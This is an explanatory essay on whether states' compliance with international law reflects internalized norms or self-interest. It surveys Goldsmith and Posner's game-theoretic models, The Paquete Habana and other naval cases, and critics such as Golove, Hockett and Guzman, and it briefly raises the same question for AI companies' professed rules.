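# The rationalist critique of norm internalization, and how to tell whether adherence to AI rules is genuine

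## Compliance, internalization and state interest: what the dispute is about

Governments mostly follow their treaties and customary international law, and scholars disagree about why. Some hold that states come, over time, to accept the rules as their own, a process political scientists call norm internalization. The rationalist critique of this view draws on rational choice theory, which studies how actors choose the best available means to their ends. Its proponents argue that states pursue their interests, that the rules mostly require what those interests already favor, and that any acceptance of the rules explains little of states' conduct. The two sides have argued mainly over matters such as the laws of war, diplomatic immunity and trade. The same question now arises about artificial intelligence, because AI companies and governments profess to follow rules, and outsiders can learn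 little about how committed they are by watching them comply when it is easy.

A navy might leave the enemy's coastal fishing boats alone for decades, through several wars, even though it could seize them at any time. A lawyer who reads the record may conclude that the navy accepts a rule against taking such boats. Someone who knows ships may point out that a fishing boat sells for little, that its catch rots, and that a warship has to leave its station to tow it to port. Both explanations fit the navy's logbooks, which would look the same if the navy had never heard of the rule.

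The answer matters to lawyers because customary international law, on the usual definition, consists of practices that states follow generally and out of a sense of legal obligation. If the navy spares the boats only because they are not worth towing, its restraint is a habit and is not evidence of law. In their 1999 article *A Theory of Customary International Law*, the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner examined neutrality, diplomatic immunity, maritime jurisdiction and prize (the law on capturing ships and cargo at sea). They concluded that most supposed rules of custom reflect "pure coincidence of interest", meaning that each state does what the rule requires because that is its best action whatever the others do. They attributed the rest to coercion and to repeated dealings between pairs of states.

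### What the words mean

A norm is a shared standard of proper conduct for actors of a given kind, whether or not it is law. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, report general agreement on nearly this definition and say that a quality of "oughtness" sets norms apart. Navies regularly scrape their ships' hulls, but this practice is not a norm in that sense, because a captain who skips it ends up with a slow ship, whereas a captain who burns fishing boats is reproached. A norm need not be good. Finnemore and Sikkink cite racial superiority and the divine right of kings as ideas behind norms that were once powerful because enough people thought them proper or had no choice but to go along.

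Compliance is conduct that matches what a rule requires, whatever the reason for it. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, adopts a similar definition from the political scientist Oran Young. She distinguishes compliance from implementation, which means adopting domestic rules to make compliance easier, and from effectiveness, which means easing the problem that prompted the rule. For example, a navy that orders its ships to spare fishing boats but keeps taking them has implemented the rule without complying, while one that spares every boat as its blockade starves the fishing villages has complied without the rule being effective.

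Compliance is observable in principle but hard to measure in practice. Simmons notes that drafters leave agreements open to several readings, governments deliberately obscure their conduct, and it is unclear what belongs in the denominator of a compliance rate. For a rule against seizing boats, the denominator would have to include the boats a navy could have taken but let go, and logbooks seldom record what a captain did not do. Scholars who look at the same conduct can therefore disagree sharply over whether law governs most of foreign policy or hardly affects it.

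To internalize a rule is to accept it as a reason for action in itself, apart from reward, punishment or advantage. An officer has internalized the rule about fishing boats if he would spare them even when they were worth taking and nobody would ever find out. Watching him in ordinary circumstances can't settle whether he has, because that depends on his reasons and on what he would do in circumstances that may never arise. Finnemore and Sikkink grant that researchers can have only indirect evidence of norms, but they add, fairly, that the same is true of interests and threats.

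State interest is a state's ranking of outcomes, which most rationalist models take from its leaders' preferences. Nobody has observed one of these rankings either, which counts against the critics. Posner's own formula makes the national interest a combination of security, wealth and similar goods. A 2009 reply to him on Crooked Timber, an academic group blog, argues that this formula is too vague to explain much because it leaves open what a state's interests are. If the navy's interest covers only money and its warships' time, the theory predicts that it will start seizing fishing boats once they become valuable enough. But if that interest includes a minister's wish to think well of himself, sparing the boats can always serve it, and the theory no longer predicts seizures.

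### How a rule becomes a state's own

The critics mainly target two accounts. One, by Harold Koh, an American international lawyer, describes a process that runs from interaction through interpretation to internalization. A campaigner, a sympathetic official or a network of activists provokes a dispute in a forum where a government has to answer. With allies, they press for an authoritative interpretation of the rule, then work to incorporate it into domestic law. After enough rounds, obedience becomes part of how the government runs and how its officials understand what they want. In the navy's case, a boat owner might sue over a seizure and win, the fleet might write the judgment into its standing orders, and a later generation of officers would obey the orders because they are the navy's orders.

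Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms take hold in stages. First, people who campaign for a new standard, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments to adopt it. Once adoption passes a tipping point, which they place at no less than about a third of the world's states, it speeds up into what they call a cascade. Some 60 states supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines by May 1997, and 124 signed the Ottawa treaty that December. States join a cascade for legitimacy, esteem and the comfort of conforming with their peers. Internalization comes last, when actors take the norm for granted and conform almost automatically. Professional training and habit help produce it.

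Rationalists can accept much of this. A government that signs because being seen as a rogue would lose it trust abroad or support at home is weighing consequences. Finnemore and Sikkink themselves object to setting norms against rational choice, because norm campaigners plan and calculate like anyone else. They also point out that rational actors can care about more than material things. The dispute is about the last stage, internalization.

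The two accounts mean slightly different things by internalization. Koh's version includes incorporation into domestic law, which anyone can look up. For example, Simmons mentions that Britain and the United States copied international rules on the conduct of war into their military handbooks. But she remarks that where a country absorbs an international rule easily, one can wonder whether it would have behaved much differently without the rule. Finnemore and Sikkink's version is a state of mind in which the officer never considers taking the boats. This still falls short of acceptance in the strict sense, because an officer who has never considered it may have no attachment to the rule and may drop it the first time somebody shows him he could profit by breaking it.

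Finnemore and Sikkink look for norms in talk, because people who feel bound by a standard, or who know that others do, explain and excuse their conduct. When the United States argued that it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized a norm against them, since otherwise it would have had nothing to justify. Such talk is good evidence that a norm exists but no evidence that the speaker has internalized it, and in this case the speaker was declining to follow it. Full internalization is also hard to detect this way, because on their own account actors who have fully internalized a norm stop discussing whether to conform. An admiralty that never debates seizing fishing boats may take the rule against it for granted, or may never have thought the boats worth discussing.

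Later work on norms has criticized this part of the model. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) treats norms as contested by nature, even at the end of a cascade, and redefines the last stage as the one in which a norm has formal validity, social recognition and cultural validation among its stakeholders at the same time. If that is right, debate continues after a norm is internalized, and observers have more evidence to work with than the absence of debate. But a government can grant formal validity, and appear to recognize the norm, for reasons of convenience, which makes it harder to answer the critics.

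### What "epiphenomenal" means

Realists, who hold that power decides relations among states far more than law does, typically regard international law as what Simmons calls "merely an epiphenomenon of interests". An epiphenomenon accompanies a behavior without causing it. For example, falling air pressure both moves a barometer's needle and brings a storm, so the needle predicts the storm very well, but breaking the barometer would not prevent it.

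The same diagram fits the navy. Interest is at the top, in this case the fact that the boats are not worth taking. One arrow runs from interest to conduct, the sparing of the boats. Another runs from interest to the talk of obligation, because a government that means to spare the boats anyway loses nothing by calling its restraint lawful, and gains some credit by it. No arrow runs from the talk to the conduct. The two still occur together year after year, so an observer who saw only these two would conclude that the sense of obligation was producing the restraint.

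Koh's diagram adds a box for acceptance of the rule, which builds up over years of interaction and shapes both the talk and the conduct. Under ordinary conditions the two diagrams predict the same behavior, so observing that behavior cannot show which is right. Social scientists call this observational equivalence. The predictions differ only when conditions change. If the price of boats triples and acceptance stays the same, we would expect seizures under the interest diagram, but under Koh's we would expect at least some captains to hold back.

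High rates of compliance therefore do not change realists' minds. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of realism, conceded that states had "scrupulously observed" international law in most instances over four centuries, but he attributed this to interests that happened to converge and to the prevailing balance of power. Simmons finds the same problem in the studies available to her. Much of what states do is consistent with the law, but showing that the law influenced their behavior has been far harder.

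Some constructivists, the scholars who study how shared ideas shape what states want, would not draw the diagram at all, because they see a norm as a reason for acting and not as a cause in the physical sense. Finnemore and Sikkink make this reservation too. But whatever we call the link, we can still ask whether the navy would have taken the boats if it had not accepted the rule, and the critics answer that it would have behaved the same.

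### Three claims under one name

Critics of internalization make at least three claims, though they often write as if they were making only one. Evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

The boldest claim is that norms have no effect on conduct. John Mearsheimer, an American realist, came close to it in the 1990s when he argued that international institutions mirror the distribution of power and have very little influence of their own on what states do. The French realist Raymond Aron had earlier written that law can only "ratify the fate of arms", and he warned against judging it by "peaceful periods and secondary problems". Fishing boats are a secondary problem, so he would not have taken decades of restraint towards them as evidence of the law's strength. On this view, the navy would behave exactly the same if the norm did not exist.

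Robert Keohane and other rational institutionalists (Simmons calls their approach rational functionalism) hold that norms affect conduct by changing incentives. States make agreements to solve shared problems that they cannot easily solve any other way. An agreement settles what counts as a breach and makes breaches easier to detect, so a government that cheats for a quick gain can expect to lose more later, mainly in reputation. Once there is a known rule against seizing fishing boats, a captain who seizes one damages his country's standing with neutral powers and invites the enemy to do the same. If the rule were abolished, seizures might soon begin. But on the institutionalist view internalization is epiphenomenal, because captains would go on sparing the boats even if they stopped believing in the rule, as long as the penalties stayed in place.

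The most modest claim is that a theory of what states do can manage without internalization, even if internalization exists and plenty of officials are sincere. Goldsmith and Posner's central argument is of this kind. They maintain that interest best explains customary practices, and they can argue this without examining anyone's motives. The claim is hard to refute, since only conduct that interest cannot account for counts against it, however many officers are sincere. It also proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest, because a theory can leave out a real cause and still predict well if that cause usually leads to the same conduct as the causes it includes. Someone who knows only what the boats are worth may predict the navy's conduct correctly nearly every time, even if most of the officers would have spared a valuable boat, because valuable boats hardly ever sailed past.

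Goldsmith and Posner's position depends on the kind of case. Where states' interests simply coincide, they hold that the rule changes no one's behavior, which is Mearsheimer's position applied to one class of rules. Where two states deal with each other repeatedly, they hold that each side's expectations about what counts as cheating matter a good deal, which puts them much closer to Keohane. Proof that a treaty changed its members' conduct would count against Mearsheimer but not Keohane. Evidence against Keohane would have to show governments still keeping a rule after the penalties for breaking it have gone and the gains from breaking it have grown, and would have to account for governments choosing which rules to sign. To count against Goldsmith and Posner's claim about explanation, such cases would also have to be common enough to make a theory that ignores acceptance of rules regularly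 wrong.

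## Four ways self-interest can look like obedience to a rule

Goldsmith and Posner classify the conduct of states using elementary game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. They set out four models in *A Theory of Customary International Law* and reuse them in their 2005 book, *The Limits of International Law*. Each model has two states, two possible actions for each state, and a payoff for every combination of actions, which is a number for how much a state values the result. In all four, a state can follow a rule for decades without caring about it, because Goldsmith and Posner deliberately exclude any wish to obey the law from a state's interests. The payoffs in the tables below are illustrative.

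### Coincidence of interest

Suppose a captured fishing boat sells for 1 and towing it to port costs the navy 3, so seizing the boat leaves the navy 2 worse off than letting it go. Two navies at war, A and B, both face this choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B spares boats | B seizes boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares boats** | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |
| **A seizes boats** | −2, 0 | −2, −2 |

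A does best to spare B's boats whatever B does. If B spares A's boats, A gets 0 by sparing B's and −2 by seizing them. If B seizes A's boats, both of A's payoffs fall by the same amount, so sparing is still better.

This pattern ends once a boat sells for more than 3, when both navies start seizing boats. Only the price matters, so A would act the same way towards a weaker enemy, a treacherous one, or one it expected never to meet again.

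### Coordination

Warships on night patrol have to tell fishing boats from ships running a blockade, so both navies benefit if all fishing boats carry the same lantern. Either white or green would work.

| | B's boats carry white | B's boats carry green |
|---|---|---|
| **A's boats carry white** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A's boats carry green** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both sides use white, a state that switches to green alone sees its payoff fall from 2 to 0, so the practice lasts without any punishment. Green would last just as well, so a proclamation, a treaty or an accident of history has to settle the color. The rule therefore has a real effect even on a purely rationalist account, since everybody would carry green if the proclamation had named it. It works by letting each side know what to expect of the other, and nobody needs to believe that white is the proper color.

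If B switches to green lamps, A stops complying and switches too as soon as it can buy them. A keeps complying if the price of white lamps rises, as long as the extra cost stays below 2.

### Coercion

Here one of the two states is stronger. The weaker state would gain 2 by taking the stronger state's fishing boats, but the stronger state can impose a penalty of 5 in response, perhaps by shelling a harbor. The table shows only the weaker state's payoffs.

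| | Strong state punishes | Strong state does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak state spares boats** | 0 | 0 |
| **Weak state seizes boats** | −3 | 2 |

A weak state that is sure of the penalty leaves the boats alone. If it puts the chance of punishment at p, it expects 2 − 5p from a seizure, which is positive whenever p is below 0.4. So compliance ends when a change in power, or anything else, lowers its estimate of p below that level. The strong state may not think the penalty is worth imposing, for example when its fleet is busy elsewhere. Nothing in this model restrains the strong state, which can go on taking the weak one's boats if they are worth having.

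### Cooperation

Now suppose boats are worth taking, but each side would rather keep its own fishing fleet at sea. If both navies spare boats, each gets 3. If one seizes boats and the other doesn't, the first gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both seize boats, each gets 1.

| | B spares boats | B seizes boats |
|---|---|---|
| **A spares boats** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A seizes boats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

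Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gains by seizing, getting 5 instead of 3 if B holds back and 1 instead of 0 if B seizes. B can reason the same way, so two navies that meet only once both seize and end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3.

Repeated meetings can change the outcome. Suppose the navies face the same choice every season, and each spares the other's boats until the other takes one, after which it seizes boats for good. This policy of permanent retaliation is known as a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be what a payoff of 1 next season is worth to a government today. It lies between 0 and 1, and a patient government has a high one. Sparing the boats every season is worth

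3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Seizing them now brings 5 this season and 1 in every season after that, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint lasts if it is worth at least as much as seizing. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what a navy gains by cheating once, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other side retaliates. With δ at 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, so the navy holds back. With δ at 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7, so it cheats.

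Compliance therefore ends when a government loses patience. Patience here depends on how likely the government thinks the war is to continue, as well as on temperament. A government might value next season's payoff at 0.9 of this season's but give the war an even chance of ending before then. Its effective discount factor is then 0.45, so it starts seizing boats. If the payoff from cheating rises from 5 to 8, the discount factor has to reach about 0.71 to sustain compliance.

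### One record, four explanations

Under all four models, and under Koh's account, A's logbooks would show that A sighted boats and left them alone. The table lists the changes that would end compliance under each of the four models.

| | Boats become more valuable | Partner departs from the rule | Punishing state weakens | Government becomes less patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coincidence** | Ends once a boat fetches more than 3 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
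| **Coordination** | No effect while matching still pays | Ends | No effect | No effect |
| **Coercion** | Ends once the gain exceeds 5 | No effect | Ends once the chance of a penalty falls below 0.4 | Little effect if the penalty comes quickly |
| **Cooperation** | Raises the patience required | Ends | Ends if the partner can no longer hit back | Ends below 0.5 |

If a navy starts seizing boats when they become valuable, that rules out coordination but fits the other three models. It also fits a navy that sincerely accepted the rule but gave in to temptation, so an observer has to look at more than price.

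### Fishing boats, neutral cargoes, coastal waters and ambassadors

Goldsmith and Posner apply the models to rules that lawyers had long treated as settled custom, including the rule that navies spare coastal fishing boats in wartime. In April 1898 American warships blockading Cuba caught two fishing smacks, the *Paquete Habana* and the *Lola*, on their way home to Havana with fresh fish. A prize court condemned the boats, and they sold at auction for $490 and $800. In 1900, in the famous case *The Paquete Habana*, the United States Supreme Court ordered the government to compensate the owners. Justice Horace Gray traced the practice of sparing such boats back to an order by Henry IV of England in 1403, and held that it had become law.

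Goldsmith and Posner don't find such a rule in the history. They argue that navies left fishing boats alone when the boats were not worth the trouble of capturing, and took them when they were. Some of Gray's evidence supports this view. He recounted that Britain ordered the capture of French fishing boats in 1801, when it suspected France of using their crews to man its war fleet. Admiral William Sampson, who commanded the blockade in 1898, wanted the Cuban fishing crews held as prisoners because many were trained seamen who had served in the Spanish navy. In both episodes the boats or their crews had gained military value and restraint gave way, as the coincidence model predicts. But the custom as Gray stated it protected only fishermen who took no part in the war, so a lawyer can read the same episodes as a rule with an exception.

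The rule for neutral shipping was "free ships, free goods", under which a neutral flag protects enemy goods on board unless they are contraband. The main European powers endorsed it in Paris in 1856. Goldsmith and Posner examine its record in later wars, including the American Civil War, and conclude that belligerents respected neutral cargoes when they had little to gain by stopping them, or when the neutral was too strong to offend. The record is therefore a mixture of coincidence and coercion.

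Goldsmith and Posner also dispute the usual account that nineteenth-century states agreed that a country controls the sea for three miles off its coast. Coordination would be a natural explanation for a shared boundary, since both sides gain from knowing where it lies, but they argue that there was no uniform line to explain. Norway and Sweden claimed four miles, for example, and Spain six. Where a state did stop at three, Goldsmith and Posner attribute it to the expense of patrolling farther out, or to Britain, which wanted narrow belts and had the navy to deter wider claims.

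Ambassadors' immunity is their main case of cooperation. A host government can often gain by arresting a foreign envoy or opening his bags. It holds back because its own envoy lives in the other capital and both governments expect to keep needing embassies. The model predicts trouble where a government expects little from the relationship. Iran's revolutionary government, which endorsed the seizure of the American embassy in 1979, fits that prediction. The American response fits less well, because Washington froze Iranian assets and eventually expelled Iran's diplomats but did not lock them up in return, the obvious move in a two-player game. American officials may have thought the rule binding whatever Iran did, or they may have worried about the many other governments with embassies in Washington, and a two-state model includes neither motive.

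### What the historians object to

Golove (2006), in *Leaving Customary International Law Where It Is*, attacks the way Goldsmith and Posner use history. He complains that they guess at motives from events despite "mountains" of direct evidence about what the decision-makers were thinking, and that guesses made this way unsurprisingly confirm self-interest every time. He calls their account of neutral shipping in the Civil War "cherry-picked". On his reading of the documents, custom played a "surprisingly robust role" in the long-running disputes between the United States and Britain over the rights of neutrals and belligerents. Detlev Vagts, a self-described traditionalist, had already disputed an earlier version of the case studies.

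The *Trent* affair of 1861 illustrates the disagreement between the two sides. A Union captain stopped a British mail steamer and took off two Confederate envoys. Britain demanded them back and sent troops to Canada. Secretary of State William Seward gave them up, with a long legal argument that the captain should have brought the ship before a prize court. The events alone look like coercion, but in the correspondence two governments argue over what the law required. Seward's letter settles little, because a minister who has to give way would rather lose a legal argument than yield to a threat. Private letters and cabinet papers are better evidence because nobody wrote them to impress London, and Golove faults Goldsmith and Posner for neglecting this kind of evidence.

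Hockett (2006) makes a more philosophical version of the complaint in *The Limits of Their World*. He argues that anyone who explains conduct without reference to the reasons people give for it must either suppose hidden processes or accuse those people of dishonesty. This dilemma doesn't hold for the coincidence model, because an admiral can sincerely believe that the law forbids taking fishing boats even if he would have left them alone without the law. The objection is stronger against the coercion and cooperation models, which assume that officials weigh penalties and future dealings. If the files show that nobody weighed them, Goldsmith and Posner have to fall back on claiming that states act as if somebody had.

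Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, is a more awkward critic for Goldsmith and Posner because he is a rationalist himself and accepts their assumption that states are selfish and rational. He objects that a case study of custom shows at most that one rule failed to influence one state at a particular time, so their four case studies can't establish that custom has no "exogenous influence" (influence of its own) on what states do. A single real counterexample would refute that claim, and if Golove is right about the Civil War, one of their own cases is a counterexample.

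Lincoln's cabinet may have studied the law of neutrality with great care because Britain cared about it and had the larger navy. Such care would prove the rationalist critics wrong about the influence of custom but would leave open whether anyone had internalized the custom.

### Custom among many states

Goldsmith and Posner's four models all deal with pairs of states. Goldsmith and Posner explain worldwide customs mostly as many pairs that happen to behave alike, and doubt that large groups can sustain real cooperation. Hockett faults them for never justifying this attachment to bilateral and static analysis, but they do give one reason, using overfishing as the example. If one fleet overfishes, the others could retaliate by overfishing forever, but they suggest the others would not, because that would ruin the fishery for the punishers too.

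In *The Customary International Law Game*, Norman and Trachtman (2005) concede that permanent retaliation is a weak threat, because once someone has cheated, everybody, including the victim, would do better to go back to cooperating, and a would-be cheat can foresee this. But game theorists have worked out punishments without this defect. One is penance, or "getting even", in which the cheat has to keep the rule for a while as the victim breaks it, and then both go back to cooperating.

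In the fishing-boat game, a navy that had seized boats would do penance for one season by sparing the enemy's boats while the enemy seized its own. That season it gets 0 and the enemy gets 5. Cheating and then doing penance brings 5 and then 0, while honesty brings 3 each season, so honesty is at least as good if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3. The cheat will go through with the penance if δ ≥ 1/3, because refusing gains it 1 now and loses it 3 next season. The victim has no reason to waive the punishment, since it gets 5 instead of 3. This rule requires somewhat more patience than permanent retaliation does, but it makes the threat believable. Norman and Trachtman also cite the law of state responsibility, under which a wrongdoer owes reparation. As with penance, the wrongdoer bears a loss and the relationship then continues.

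Norman and Trachtman's model extends the prisoner's dilemma to many states and identifies conditions under which keeping a custom is plausible. They start with the value of cooperation compared with defection, the number of states effectively involved, and whether each additional state makes cooperation more valuable. Another state can raise that value, as when another navy adopts a common lantern, or lower it, as when another fleet arrives at a fishing ground. The number of states effectively involved can be as small as two. In 1960 the International Court of Justice accepted that a custom could exist between Portugal and India alone.

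Other conditions include how patient the states are, how often and for how long they expect to meet, their other dealings with each other, and what they can find out about each other's conduct. Information makes a large difference in the fishing-boat game. If a navy can seize boats for two seasons before anyone finds out, it gets 5 twice before its payoff falls to 1. Under permanent retaliation, restraint then requires 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ², so the discount factor has to be at least about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

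The remaining difficulty is who does the punishing. If A takes B's boats, why should C, which has lost nothing, spoil its relations with A? Norman and Trachtman acknowledge that critics in the literature on social norms argue that punishing on someone else's behalf is not rational for the individual player. They cite work that tries to build incentives to punish into the players' strategies. They also suggest, in a footnote, that internalization could serve as an enforcement tool, because states may persuade one another to use their domestic courts to secure compliance. This is Koh's process with a rationalist motive, and a government might agree to it without liking the rule.

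They establish only a possibility. They find no reason in theory, or in others' data, to think custom "generally epiphenomenal", and they propose ways to test the model. Whether a given custom meets the conditions is a factual question that a model can't settle.

Guzman thinks that world trade does meet them. Goldsmith and Posner agree that trade among many countries is a many-player prisoner's dilemma, but they maintain that the rules meant to solve it have failed, which Guzman calls incorrect. Under the most-favored-nation clause, a country that lowers a tariff for one member of the trading system must lower it for all, so each concession benefits countries that gave nothing for it. No government would accept this if bargaining really went on in pairs. Governments do accept it, he argues, because they look at the total across all their dealings, giving more than they get with one country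 and getting more than they give with another.

### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

Guzman's own theory still assumes that states are selfish, but gives three reasons for them to obey rules: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Suppose A takes B's fishing boats in breach of a rule. B may reciprocate by no longer sparing A's boats, since it gets nothing in return for sparing them. B may also retaliate by closing its ports to A's trade, losing money itself in order to hurt A, which makes sense only if it deters later breaches. A's reputation may also suffer, because C, D and E, who have lost nothing, may conclude that A's promises are less reliable than they thought.

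Reputation partly explains who punishes. C can punish A without sacrificing anything for B, just by protecting itself the next time it deals with A. It might ask for payment in advance or refuse a deal it would otherwise have made. Suppose A has the same arrangement with ten countries and cheats one of them, gaining 2. If only the victim withdraws, A loses 2 a season, and restraint requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, as before. If all ten withdraw, A loses 20 a season, and a discount factor of about 0.09 is enough. This assumes that A can cheat only one country at a time. If it could cheat all ten at once, restraint would again require a discount factor of at least 0.5.

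This mechanism works only if other governments hear about the breach, agree that it was one, and see it as evidence of how A will behave elsewhere. A new government can blame the breach on the old one. And a leader who cares more about looking dangerous than about looking reliable may benefit from breaking a rule in public.

Posner and Goldsmith (2021) argue in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* that their book has aged well, partly because its skeptical, social-scientific method has become a normal way to study international law. Even if they are right, the method's acceptance does not justify their pessimism, since Guzman uses much the same method and sees no theoretical reason to conclude that international law is ineffective.

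A rule can constrain a government that has never accepted it and cares only about its reputation. Suppose the price of boats has risen, so that one sells for 4 and still costs 3 to bring in. A's navy would gain 1 by taking it. But neutral merchants are watching, and they know of a rule against taking fishing boats. If A breaks the rule, they will charge more for coal and credit, which would cost A 2 in present value. So A lets the boat go, even if its admiral sees no merit in the rule.

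Without the rule, the admiral would have taken the boat. The merchants would have learned from the seizure that A wants boats, but not whether it keeps its commitments, so they would have had no reason to raise their prices. The rule therefore changes what A does, although nobody in A's admiralty has accepted it. In this example, A's restraint depends on the merchants, and the admiral will order the seizure if none are in sight or if the boat fetches 6.

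## Whether the critique proves its conclusion or assumes it

Goldsmith and Posner's models show that selfish governments could have produced the conduct that lawyers put down to a sense of obligation. Their conclusion is stronger. Near the end of the 2005 book they write that self-interest is the best explanation of why states comply, and that internalization, habit and the moral pull of the law are not. Four steps lead from the models to that conclusion:

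1. For every pattern of compliance, at least one of the four models (coincidence of interest, coordination, coercion, cooperation) can produce it.
2. Adding a preference for complying with the law explains nothing further.
3. Of two explanations that account for the same facts, we should prefer the simpler.
4. Internalization therefore does no work in explaining what states do.

### Reading interests off conduct

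Step 1 is trivially true, because payoffs can be chosen to fit any record of behavior. For any logbook of captures and releases, we can assign each day a payoff of 1 to what the navy did and 0 to what it didn't do. The coincidence model then reproduces the logbook perfectly, but it could reproduce the opposite logbook in the same way.

No scholar assigns payoffs this crudely, but Goldsmith and Posner have a lot of freedom in assigning them, because they "avoid strong assumptions about the content of state interests" and let interests vary with the context. Hockett calls interests of this kind "infinitely plastic". In his view, a theory that no conceivable evidence could show to be false gives us no information about the world. He allows that such a theory may still be useful for showing what we commit ourselves to when we accept its premises. The four models are useful in that way, but Goldsmith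 and Posner offer them as explanations of what states did.

Hockett points out that the United States has not seized the petroleum reserves of Canada or Mexico. Under the coincidence model, the reason must be that it has no interest in them, which is hard to believe. Hockett thinks that respect for borders among American officials and the public may be a better explanation. As Hockett foresees, a defender of the models can switch to the cooperation model and argue that Canada and Mexico could make a seizure cost more than the oil is worth. That may well be right, but the defender has then changed both the model and the payoffs after seeing the conduct, and could have done the same whatever the United States had done.

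Economists face a similar problem with shoppers and answer it with "revealed preference", the idea that what people buy shows what they want. In *International organization*, a 1986 survey of that field, the leading constructivists Kratochwil and Ruggie object that this only moves the problem into an assumption. The objection is sound if interests may vary with context, because then no two choices have to be consistent. But if the analyst holds the payoffs fixed, choices can contradict them. For example, a navy contradicts the coincidence model if it tows in a boat worth 4 in May but lets one worth 6 go in June, when towing costs 3 both times.

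It would be better to measure a state's interest using evidence that is independent of the conduct it is supposed to explain and that predates it. Auction records give the price of boats, and coal bills and station logs give a rough cost of towing. The best comparison would be with vessels of the same size and value that no custom protected, such as small coastal traders. Suppose the fleet tows in traders whenever they fetch more than 3. We can then infer that towing costs the navy 3 before we look at any fishing boats. If the fleet also takes fishing boats that fetch more than 3, the coincidence model has passed a test it could have failed. If the fleet lets fishing boats go until they fetch 5, something other than price or towing cost must explain the difference of 2.

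The other models need different advance measurements. For coercion, the analyst needs to know how likely the weaker government thought a penalty was, and for cooperation, how long it expected to keep dealing with the other side. Cabinet papers and the rates that lenders and insurers charged at the time provide some of this information. Without any such measurement, step 1 shows only that self-interest could have been the cause.

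### The preference that Goldsmith and Posner left out

Step 2 concerns what happens if we add a wish to comply. Let V be what a boat fetches, C the cost of towing it, and w the weight a navy gives to keeping the rule for its own sake. The navy seizes the boat if

V − C > w.

Goldsmith and Posner set w at zero. They argue that a successful theory has to show why states comply "rather than assuming that they have a preference for doing so". They are right that if analysts can give w any value they like, it can explain every spared boat and is therefore uninformative. But their own payoffs have the same defect when nobody has measured them. Hockett applies the same demand to the coincidence model, which ought to show why states have no interest in departing from a practice instead of assuming it.

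The comparison with coastal traders gives w a value. If the fleet takes traders above 3 and fishing boats only above 5, then w is 2. The fleet should again take fishing boats only above 5 next year, and should do the same against a weaker enemy. The gap doesn't have to come from acceptance of the rule, because the neutral merchants' higher prices for coal and credit would have the same effect. So whether a preference for complying explains anything has to be settled case by case, and step 2 can't be treated as a general truth.

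Goldsmith and Posner leave a preference for complying with international law out of their model for methodological reasons, and they describe its existence as an empirical question. But Guzman points out that they write in one place that "we consistently exclude one preference from the state's interest calculation" and say in another that they have argued that states have not internalized the law. We can't conclude that states lack a motive from a model that leaves it out. An engineer who ignores air resistance when calculating how long an object takes to fall has to time the fall to learn whether air resistance matters, and it matters much more for a feather than for a stone.

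Guzman considers three ways of reading the book. If it only recommends studying states as if they were selfish, it assumes its result and adds little to what political scientists had long been saying. If it is mainly an empirical work, he objects that it generalizes from a few case studies. He thinks it most reasonable to read the book as theory, but then its pessimistic conclusions don't follow from its premises. Goldsmith and Posner (2006), in *The New International Law Scholarship*, replied to their critics on method and restated what they called their "distinctive empirical claims". They therefore accept that the question has to be settled by evidence, so their argument depends on the historical cases that Golove and others dispute.

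The exclusion is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only the wish to comply with international law. A government that spares fishermen because its ministers think it cruel to ruin poor families acts on a preference the models permit. A state could therefore have fully internalized a moral norm against harming fishermen and still count as self-interested in the models' sense. The critique would then be correct about law as such but would not apply to much of what Finnemore and Sikkink mean by a norm.

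Step 3, the appeal to simplicity, depends on the first two. Hockett measures simplicity by the number of independent causes a theory needs, and he treats it as one merit among several, which evidence would probably outweigh in a conflict. The theory that uses interest alone has one kind of motive, but it also has four models, and the analyst has to pick a model and supply the payoffs for each case. Including w adds one quantity. If w stays the same from case to case, the analyst may not have to adjust the payoffs every time a navy lets a valuable boat go, and the theory with w could turn out to be simpler. Hockett concludes that the traditional lawyers' theories beat Goldsmith and Posner's on every count, which seems too generous, because the traditional lawyers haven't measured their causes either.

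### Whether the turmoil since 2005 vindicates the skeptics

In their 2021 retrospective, Posner and Goldsmith defend the exclusion in the same terms and claim that events have supported their view. They write that the idealistic view of international law that the book attacked is "in shambles" because it can't explain the turmoil in international politics.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. China rejected an arbitral tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea in 2016. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear new cases. These events do count against the expectation that states would grow steadily more law-abiding.

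It is less clear that the trading system's troubles support the skeptics' own theory. When the system was working well, a skeptic would have said that its rules suited the members' interests. When the United States turned against the appeals body, a skeptic could say that American interests had changed, perhaps because of China's growth. Both statements may be true, but a theory that also fit the calm years gains little support from the turmoil unless its proponents predicted which interests would shift and which rules would weaken first.

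The events also fit the view that norms once mattered and have since weakened. Evidence of weakening would be evidence against the boldest form of the critique, because a rule that never affected conduct has no effect to lose. To tell the two views apart, we would want to know whether American officials lost faith in trade adjudication before or after it stopped serving American interests. We would also want to look at governments whose interests had changed less. In 2020 the European Union, China and some other members set up a substitute appeals arrangement among themselves. They may have believed in adjudication or simply continued to benefit from it, and their joining doesn't show which.

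### A cause that isn't needed may still be there

Suppose a prisoner has given his word not to escape, and the guards lock his cell anyway. The lock is enough to explain why he is still there in the morning, but it doesn't show that his word means nothing to him. We would learn more about that if a guard accidentally left the door unlocked.

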